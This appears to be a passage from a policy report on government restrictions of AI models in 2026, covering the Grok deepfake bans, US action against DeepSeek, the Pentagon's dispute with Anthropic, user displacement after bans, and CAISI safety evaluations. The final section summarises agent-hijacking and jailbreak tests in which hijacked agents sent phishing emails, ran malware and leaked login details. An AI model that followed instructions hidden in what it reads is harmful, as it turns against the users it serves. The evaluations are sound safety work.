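Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available inside the social network X. In January 2026, people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and judged their replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance" (Fortune, 2026). Indonesia restricted access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines also banned it.

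On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This change applied to all users worldwide. X also began blocking users from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing, but only in countries where such images are illegal.

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok in late January after confirming that new safeguards were in place. Indonesia let Grok resume on 1 February "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had promised to comply better with Indonesian law, and officials would keep checking whether its measures worked after Grok's return. Marketing-Interactive reported that they could reimpose the ban if they found violations.

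The two blocks probably contributed to the changes, but xAI was also under pressure from authorities in other countries, who objected to the same images. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia deserve more credit for the assurances X gave them directly than for the worldwide limit on editing photographs.

### The US ban on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security's order of July 2026 has no known condition that DeepSeek could meet to have it lifted. Its exceptions are for agencies. The statute allowed officials to offer DeepSeek terms beforehand, but there is no public sign that they did.

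The department objects mainly because of China's law on state access to data, and DeepSeek can't change that law. An American host could run the weights and keep all the data in the United States, but this wouldn't satisfy the order, which also bars products built on DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek isn't known to have changed anything in response. Even a clear condition might not have helped much, because federal agencies were unlikely to be an important source of revenue.

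### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

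In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security rather than as a supply-chain risk.

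Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Pentagon offices then had 180 days to remove Claude.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a say in operations. He later said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify that operation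 as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

A commander has to know that software will work during an operation, and a supplier that keeps a say over some lawful uses makes that less certain. The government can make this argument without assuming that Anthropic is malicious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that the military must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on.

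Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human oversight. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model already in use there. This addresses the concern that Anthropic could switch the model off remotely, but it also shows a weakness in the safety commitment. The two prohibitions exist only in the contract, and Anthropic can't enforce them by technical means or directly check whether the military obeys them.

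Future versions of Claude are a harder problem for Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic could train new limits into a later model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers reduce that risk by testing each version before they approve it, though the tests may miss some behaviour.

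### The two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on most points. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. As evidence she cited an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, about the contract language: "I think we are very close here." She struck down that designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose a different supplier.

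The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the second designation. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, saying that judges should be slow to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, with or without a bad motive. The majority thought Anthropic met this test because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, whereas Lin had found retaliation.

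Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", that Congress used "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or be called a threat too. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain of their position.

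The rulings can both stand because they apply different statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling has wider consequences because it applied the same 2018 act that the Department of Homeland Security used to ban DeepSeek. An act used against a foreign developer over where it stores data can therefore also reach an American developer that keeps a safeguard in its contract.

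On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely based on three earlier cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stays in force in the meantime. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

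### What the pressure on Anthropic achieved

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions and estimates that this cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But it had already agreed during the talks to give up most of its other restrictions on military use, so the Pentagon got much of what it wanted before it made its public threat. It won no further concessions afterwards.

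The Pentagon may still get the rest of what it wanted from Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called that deal's "safety layer" "safety theater", but he runs a rival company, so his description isn't good evidence of the terms. If these competitors accept weaker limits, the pressure will have loosened the safeguards on military AI even though Anthropic didn't give way.

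### Whether conditions make the difference

| Case | Demand | What the government withheld | What the developer changed | Where the change applied | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Stop unauthorised transfers and delete exported data | No formal ban; DeepSeek suspended new downloads itself | Privacy policy and a right to refuse transfers | South Korea | Inspection before the app's return; deletion unconfirmed |
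| Italy, DeepSeek (privacy) | Protection of users' data | Access for people in Italy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Italy, DeepSeek (consumer law) | Warnings about false answers | Nothing, but fines were possible | Warnings, translated terms, promises on training | Warnings for Italian users; training possibly everywhere | Deadline of 120 days |
| Malaysia and Indonesia, Grok | An end to illegal sexualised images | The whole service | Limits on images of real people | Partly worldwide, partly geoblocked | Malaysia before readmission; Indonesia mostly after |
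| United States, DeepSeek | None stated | Use by federal civilian agencies | Nothing known | Nowhere | None |
| Pentagon, Anthropic | Permission for all lawful uses | Defence contracts and, briefly, all federal business | Dropped most military limits in talks, kept two | Military contracts | Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude |

Most governments that named a fixable fault got the developer to change its conduct. DeepSeek could be downloaded again in South Korea after about two months, and Grok was back in Indonesia after three weeks. The US ban on DeepSeek, which has no stated condition for lifting it, produced no known change. This pattern matches the prediction in the earlier worked example.

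The Pentagon failed to change Anthropic's conduct, even though its condition was as clear as any in the table, with a deadline to the hour, and the penalty was far larger than DeepSeek's loss of new downloads in South Korea. Anthropic regarded the two limits as essential to its founding purpose, whereas translating a privacy policy requires little of DeepSeek. How much a developer must give up to comply may therefore explain more of the pattern than the presence of a condition does.

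Anthropic could also recover business without conceding anything, because a preliminary injunction suspended much of the government's action for more than five months before Lin's final ruling. Conflicting signals from the government may have had a similar effect, since they gave the company less reason to believe that the ban would last. Agencies were discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and in September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the exclusion after comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, as Curi reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

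### Local and worldwide remedies

A local remedy works well if the person at risk is the user. An Italian who reads a warning about false answers gets the full benefit, even if people in Spain see a shorter one. The same is true of a South Korean who refuses to let DeepSeek send personal data abroad.

Sexualised images are different because the victim is usually someone other than the user. A geoblock in Malaysia stops people there from making an image, but someone in another country can still make one of a Malaysian woman and post it where her neighbours will see it. People in Malaysia can also get around the block by hiding their location with a virtual private network. X's worldwide limit on editing photographs therefore protects Malaysians more than the geoblock does.

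Like the images, most of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers can cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model's help with a computer virus to attack people in another. If a government bargains only over how its own residents can use a model, those residents can still be harmed by people using it elsewhere.

However, developers prefer local remedies when these cost little, as Siegmann and Anderljung's distinction between early and late changes would predict. A location check at the end of the process lets DeepSeek keep one model and show different notices in different places. DeepSeek's promises in Italy about training are the vaguest commitments by a Chinese developer in these cases, and the only ones that might change the model for everyone.

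### Hazards beyond privacy and content

No foreign government in the table got a developer to change its pre-release testing, its incident reporting or its safeguards against helping with weapons and cyberattacks. The closest case is Anthropic's cyber safeguard of June 2026, but Anthropic's own government obtained it, through an export control. The Pentagon's dispute also concerned grave hazards, but the Pentagon was pressing for fewer limits.

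One reason is that regulators used existing laws, enforced by data protection authorities, consumer authorities and pornography regulators that already had staff and powers. Their complaints were also easy to prove. Anyone can see that a website lacks a warning in Italian, and an investigator can record where an app sends data. Finding out whether a model would help someone build a weapon takes specialist testing, and confirming a fix means testing it again. The European Commission's power to fine developers under the AI Act is also new, so the lack of cases about such dangers doesn't prove that market access can't produce them.

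### How the choice of cases affects the result

These cases are well known because a government blocked a famous product or a company fought back in public, so they exclude most of the quiet successes that Drezner described. Suppose regulators make 20 demands, and 12 developers comply before anyone mentions a ban. The other eight are banned, and four of those comply later. In total, 16 of the 20 demands succeeded, but a study of the bans alone would find that only half worked. If newspapers mainly covered bans that ended in a settlement, almost all bans would seem to have worked.

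The bias can also make governments look more successful than they are. Small developers may leave a market without announcing it, and nobody counts their exits as failures. Reports tend to appear on the day a service returns, when both the company and the regulator want to describe the change as substantial. Few journalists check a year later whether the company deleted the data or the new filter still works.

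DeepSeek also accounts for four of the six rows, so the table partly reflects one company's habits. A better sample would start with every demand regulators sent, whether or not a restriction followed. Italy's competition authority comes closest to providing one, because it announced outcomes for the little-known Nova AI as well as for DeepSeek and Mistral. All three companies made commitments, but the announcement covered only cases the authority had already closed.

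## Data on where users and developers go when a model is restricted

Someone who loses access to a model can get around the restriction, switch to another model or do without. Not all of these are displacement. An Italian who reaches ChatGPT through a foreign server is still using a model that OpenAI monitors, but one who downloads open weights instead is using a model that OpenAI doesn't monitor. The evidence is strongest for individual users. The evidence on deployers comes mainly from one online marketplace, and the evidence on developers comes from a handful of cases.

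### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to them. Because the ban came suddenly and covered only one country, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT with the four after it, using Austria, France and Spain as the comparison group. The ban had no significant effect on Italian users' output overall. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban. ChatGPT's coding mistakes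 may have been slowing them down, or they may have found it distracting.

The same economists had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which the later paper replaces, they studied about 8,000 users and found that Italians' chance of releasing new software fell by roughly half for two working days. The drop appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output didn't change significantly. A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity fell 8.7% just after the ban. The effect on work therefore seems to depend heavily on which activities researchers count.

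The evidence that Italians tried to get round the ban is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) were 52 points above that estimate, and over the week they averaged 21 points above it. These are points on an index that Google scales to each country's peak, not percentages of all searches. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where a person is connecting from, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

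*Beyond Code* tracks searches for VPNs but has no daily figures for actual VPN use, and people who search for a VPN may not go on to use one. Searches fell back to their earlier level once the ban ended, which suggests that people had been looking for VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

OpenAI's filters and account rules still applied to Italians who got round the ban, even though their regulator could no longer protect them. Evading a ban this way does little damage to safeguards on the developer's servers, but it weakens the regulator's privacy protections and may mislead the developer about where its users are.

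People also get round restrictions that developers impose. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, for example. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific preprints, using a program trained to recognise words that early versions overused, such as "delve". By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and detected use was 7.7% higher in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable.

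Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to use a chatbot, so the researchers also compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was again higher in the countries with restrictions. The method can't show how people got access, and a co-author abroad may sometimes have polished the text. Still, the researchers found no sign that geoblocking kept scientists away from ChatGPT.

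### DeepSeek's share where American services are missing

Other people switch to a model they can get easily. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, its home country, in late 2025. It also had large shares in several other countries where the main American chatbots are unavailable because of US sanctions or their developers' policies.

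The table combines these shares with estimates of AI use from Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the paper behind Microsoft's method. The figure for Iran comes from Republic World (2026). The last column multiplies the two percentages, but the result is only a rough guide because they cover different periods and Microsoft doesn't explain whether DeepSeek's share counts people or visits.

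| Country | Working-age people using AI, mid-2025 | DeepSeek's market share, late 2025 | Implied share of working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 7.6% | 56% | About 4% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 49% | About 3% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 43% | About 3% |
| Iran | 9.6% | About 25% | About 2% |

DeepSeek's large market shares therefore represent few people. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that AI use has grown since the first half of 2025 by 25% in Russia, 28% in Belarus and 31% in Iran, but it doesn't update DeepSeek's shares.

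Microsoft bases the estimates on visits to AI websites from Windows computers, then adjusts for how many people in a country own a computer and how much of its internet traffic comes from phones. Misra and colleagues warn that the data are limited for Russia and Iran. Microsoft also assumes that phones account for the same share of AI use as of internet use generally. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) links DeepSeek's popularity to its place as the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, so the estimates could miss many of its users.

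How much of DeepSeek's success in these countries is due to the absence of American services is unclear. ChatGPT was never officially available there, so there is no earlier period for comparison. DeepSeek was also popular in Africa, where Microsoft estimated its use at two to four times the level in other regions and credited its free chatbot and its partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Uptake was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where people already had alternatives that suited them. Price and convenience clearly matter, but the lack of American competition probably does too, since DeepSeek's share is especially high in Belarus, Cuba and Russia.

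Data from Russian cloud companies show a different pattern. Customers of Yandex's AI platform used 597 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in the first half of 2026, 18 times as many as a year earlier. Yandex's own models accounted for 54% of them, Qwen for 21.2%, DeepSeek for 13.5% and an open-weight model from OpenAI for 7.5%. Sputnik's *媒体：俄罗斯企业加大对中国大语言模型的使用* (2026) cites these figures from the newspaper *Kommersant*. They measure text processed by businesses, while Microsoft's 43% mainly measures website visits, so the two don't contradict each other. Russian chatbots had also overtaken ChatGPT and DeepSeek by June 2026, according to VerKo's *«Алиса AI» и «ГигаЧат» обогнали ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Gemini* (2026).

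According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), Russian businesses chose Chinese models because they cost less and can run on domestic servers. Neither reason is a wish to escape safety oversight, but developers can't monitor how their models are used on those servers. OpenAI has the same problem as Qwen's developer, because Russian businesses can run its published weights even though it refuses to serve Russia.

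### Deployers after the June 2026 shutdown

The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for deployers everywhere on the same day, including Americans. That makes any switching easier to date than in Russia, but it leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Its customers can change models within minutes, so its data should show switching early. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which is unsigned, calculated each developer's share of the tokens that customers sent through OpenRouter. Fable 5 launched on 9 June and went offline on 12 June.

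| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its peak, but the table doesn't support this well. The five Chinese developers together had 66.8% in the first week and 65.8% in the last, so there was no clear net move towards them. GLM gained about as much as the other four lost, which suggests that many of its new customers had been using other Chinese models.

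Anthropic's loss also looks smaller against an earlier baseline. Its share peaked at 20.7% in the week when people were trying out Fable 5. Compared with the week before that peak, its share fell by 1.5 points. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens over the month, so Anthropic's own traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week to 5.6 trillion in the last. Many customers who lost Fable 5 may have returned to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, which still had Anthropic's safeguards.

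Another obvious explanation for GLM's rise is that Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, at a tenth of Fable 5's price. The zeros in the table also exaggerate the jump, because the analysis's daily figures show an older GLM model already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz has shown on his blog that new open models often attract a burst of use on OpenRouter. In August 2026, he calculated that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art (Tunguz, 2026). The six models that handled most of those tokens offered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. Because price matters so much on OpenRouter, GLM-5.2 would probably have won customers there in June even without an export order.

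The broader move to Chinese models on OpenRouter began before the shutdown. By mid-April, they handled more than half of the tokens counted in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times* on 12 October, reported that Chinese models had led American ones for 24 weeks in a row. That would put the start of the run in late April, more than six weeks before the order. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had also overtaken American ones in downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025.

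OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Large companies often buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and they can't change suppliers as quickly as individual programmers can. Forrester's analysts thought Anthropic would lose few existing customers, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the order and companies had little time to build it into their products. The June shutdown is therefore a weak test of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that companies had relied on for a year.

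Some reported moves were only plans. Ten days after the order, Liang (2026) reported in *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* that Microsoft was considering a modified version of DeepSeek V4 for its business assistant Copilot Cowork because of the cost of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, not the risk that the government would withdraw one. Security groups and software vendors advised companies to keep a second model ready, but this advice doesn't show how many did so or which model they picked.

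### Developers that moved abroad

The best-known company to relocate is Manus. Its parent company moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off most of its Chinese staff. Beijing later blocked the sale of Manus to Meta. Access to American capital and AI models explains the relocation better than safety rules do. The American venture capital firm Benchmark had just led a $75 million investment in the company, and US rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI firms. Manus also built its agent partly on Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

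Manus's move from China to Singapore reduced the oversight it faced, whatever the motive. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance, while China has binding rules for chatbots offered to the public there. Those rules stopped applying to Manus when it ended its service in China, which it could have done without moving its offices.

HeyGen, which makes AI-generated videos, went further and moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, closer to American customers and investors. Neither case looks like an attempt to escape regulation. The restrictions that mattered most to these companies seem to have been those on investment and supply, which officials had designed to hold back Chinese AI.

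Larger Chinese developers have stayed in China but moved some of their training abroad. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. Training abroad had increased after the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled chips at home. *The Wall Street Journal* described an earlier case in which four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers there and planned to bring the results home.

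The motive for the move is plainly chips. It has a limited effect on safety oversight, because a developer that trains a model in Malaysia must still follow Chinese or EU rules to offer it in those markets. It mainly makes it harder for US export officials to track who uses American chips. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres, partly to address this.

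### Developers that refuse customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another country where it doesn't offer its services, wherever the company operates. It said such companies might have to share data with their governments, and could use Claude to help military projects or train competing models. Anthropic gave up sales to keep more control over who used its models. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

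Anthropic also said in the announcement that companies from unsupported countries had kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Like the Italians who had used VPNs, these companies changed where they appeared to be located in order to reach a restricted model.

The new policy closed part of this route. In November 2025 ByteDance's programming tool Trae, which a Singapore subsidiary offers outside China, dropped Claude but kept other models, including American ones. But in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the answers. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, and its count includes only the accounts it detected. If the count is roughly right, refusing Chinese customers led some of the most determined ones to use accounts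 that Anthropic couldn't easily trace to them.

OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered incentives to developers who switched to their models, which suggests the companies expected developers to move but doesn't show how many did. Microsoft's cloud service continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses, so those customers could keep using the models through Microsoft.

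### Products that developers held back from the EU

Oversight is a more direct motive in Europe, where several American companies have launched AI products late or left out features.

| Product | What the developer held back | Law behind the delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | EU launch, when Bard opened to 180 countries in May 2023 | Data protection | Launched in July 2023 with more privacy controls |
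| Meta AI assistant | EU launch planned for mid-2024 | Data protection | Launched in March 2025 with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence | Use on iPhones in the EU from October 2024 | Competition (the Digital Markets Act) | Launched on 31 March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | Licence for people and companies based in the EU, from September 2024 | Mainly data protection | Llama 4 kept the exclusion in April 2025 |

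The companies' explanations deserve some caution, since a delay can also put pressure on regulators. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and Apple argued that opening its system to competitors would endanger users' privacy. But Ireland's data protection authority did intervene in two of the cases. It held up Bard until Google had answered its questions, and it asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' posts.

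None of these delays shows a developer leaving Europe to avoid safety rules. Three of the four products arrived within a year, which fits Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction of later EU launches. The laws involved were about data and competition, not dangerous capabilities. Europeans who couldn't use Bard could use ChatGPT, which was subject to the same privacy rules.

Llama is different because Meta published the weights. Its licence excluded Europeans, but anyone who found a copy online could still run it. The exclusion probably deterred companies with lawyers more than individuals. Europeans who ignored the licence had no legal right to use the model and little reason to report faults to Meta.

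### Measured and plausible displacement

Only the Italian ban has been measured well, because researchers could compare behaviour before and after it with behaviour in other countries. They found people looking for ways back to the same model, which is the mildest form of displacement. DeepSeek is popular in countries without American services, so it is plausible that users there moved to less closely monitored models, but Microsoft's data can't separate the effect of restrictions from the effect of DeepSeek being free. The June figures are consistent with a small amount of switching by deployers at most. Developers have moved companies and training abroad, but they did so to get chips, money and customers.

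Better data probably exist in company records. OpenRouter could compare what customers who used Fable 5 in its first three days used over the next month with what similar customers who hadn't tried it used. Microsoft could publish monthly figures for DeepSeek use in South Korea around the halt to new downloads in early 2025. If website use rose while the app couldn't be downloaded, that would be direct evidence that people used the website instead.

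Procurement bans are harder to study. An Australian official who can't open DeepSeek on a work computer might use an approved model, or might paste a work document into DeepSeek on a private phone. Using the phone would bypass the employer's safeguards and wouldn't appear in the employer's records. Finding out how officials respond would take an anonymous survey, ideally run both before and after the ban.

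The evidence on developers lacks a list of all AI companies that could have moved, including those that stayed, with the date of each new rule and each change of headquarters. Without such a list, a few famous moves to Singapore can look like a trend. The list would also need to record where each company trains and sells its models, because a change of headquarters alone is weak evidence of which safety rules the company has escaped.

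## Safety tests of restricted models and their developers' published commitments

When a restriction moves people to another model, safety suffers only if the new model is easier to misuse, easier for attackers to manipulate or less closely monitored. American and British testers have looked for the first two weaknesses in several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, which gained customers after Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026. A restriction could also change how a developer behaves, and the main public evidence of that is the developer's published commitments. The clearest case is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which made an international safety commitment in 2024 and was added to the US Entity List in January 2025.

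### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. The results below come from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary by NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

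The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

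A company that moves its customer-service agent from Claude to DeepSeek should worry mainly about hijacking, because hijacking harms honest users, while jailbreaks mostly help people who already mean harm.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for small differences in method to explain. But the 94% counts responses, and the summary doesn't show how many of them would have helped an attacker. It also gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, although gpt-oss is open-weight and the others are closed. A separate figure for gpt-oss would have helped show whether the weakness came from DeepSeek's training or from the lack of a closed service's filters.

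CAISI has an interest in the outcome because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and runs the Entity List. Its work includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses its new name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with dangerous abilities.

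Domestic politics can also delay publication. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

### CAISI's tests of newer Chinese models

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks. The model solved an estimated 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Overall, it trailed the leading American models by about eight months, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. These figures measure ability and don't show how well the model's safeguards work.

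CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards in more detail.

| Test | How CAISI ran it | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, asked plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them either way |
| Building an attack step by step as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones |
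| Hijacking with known attacks | The best of 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with new attacks | An automated search for attacks that suit the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

GLM-5.2 refuses a hacker who announces a criminal purpose but helps one who presents the same work as a technical task. Security researchers also build test attacks, so a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. Closed services can give vetted users more freedom, but a developer can't vet everyone who downloads a model.

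CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 with only the safeguards built into its weights. This comparison is fair for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It may understate the protection on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI didn't test.

The report is more even-handed than Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek might suggest. CAISI found that Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, had the most hijack-resistant open-weight model in the comparison. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check its own setup. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

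Given these findings, some customers who switched to GLM on OpenRouter in June may have ended up with a model that was harder to hijack, if they had been using other Chinese models. A customer who had moved from Claude would probably have lost protection.

In July 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and published the results a week after the model's launch. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

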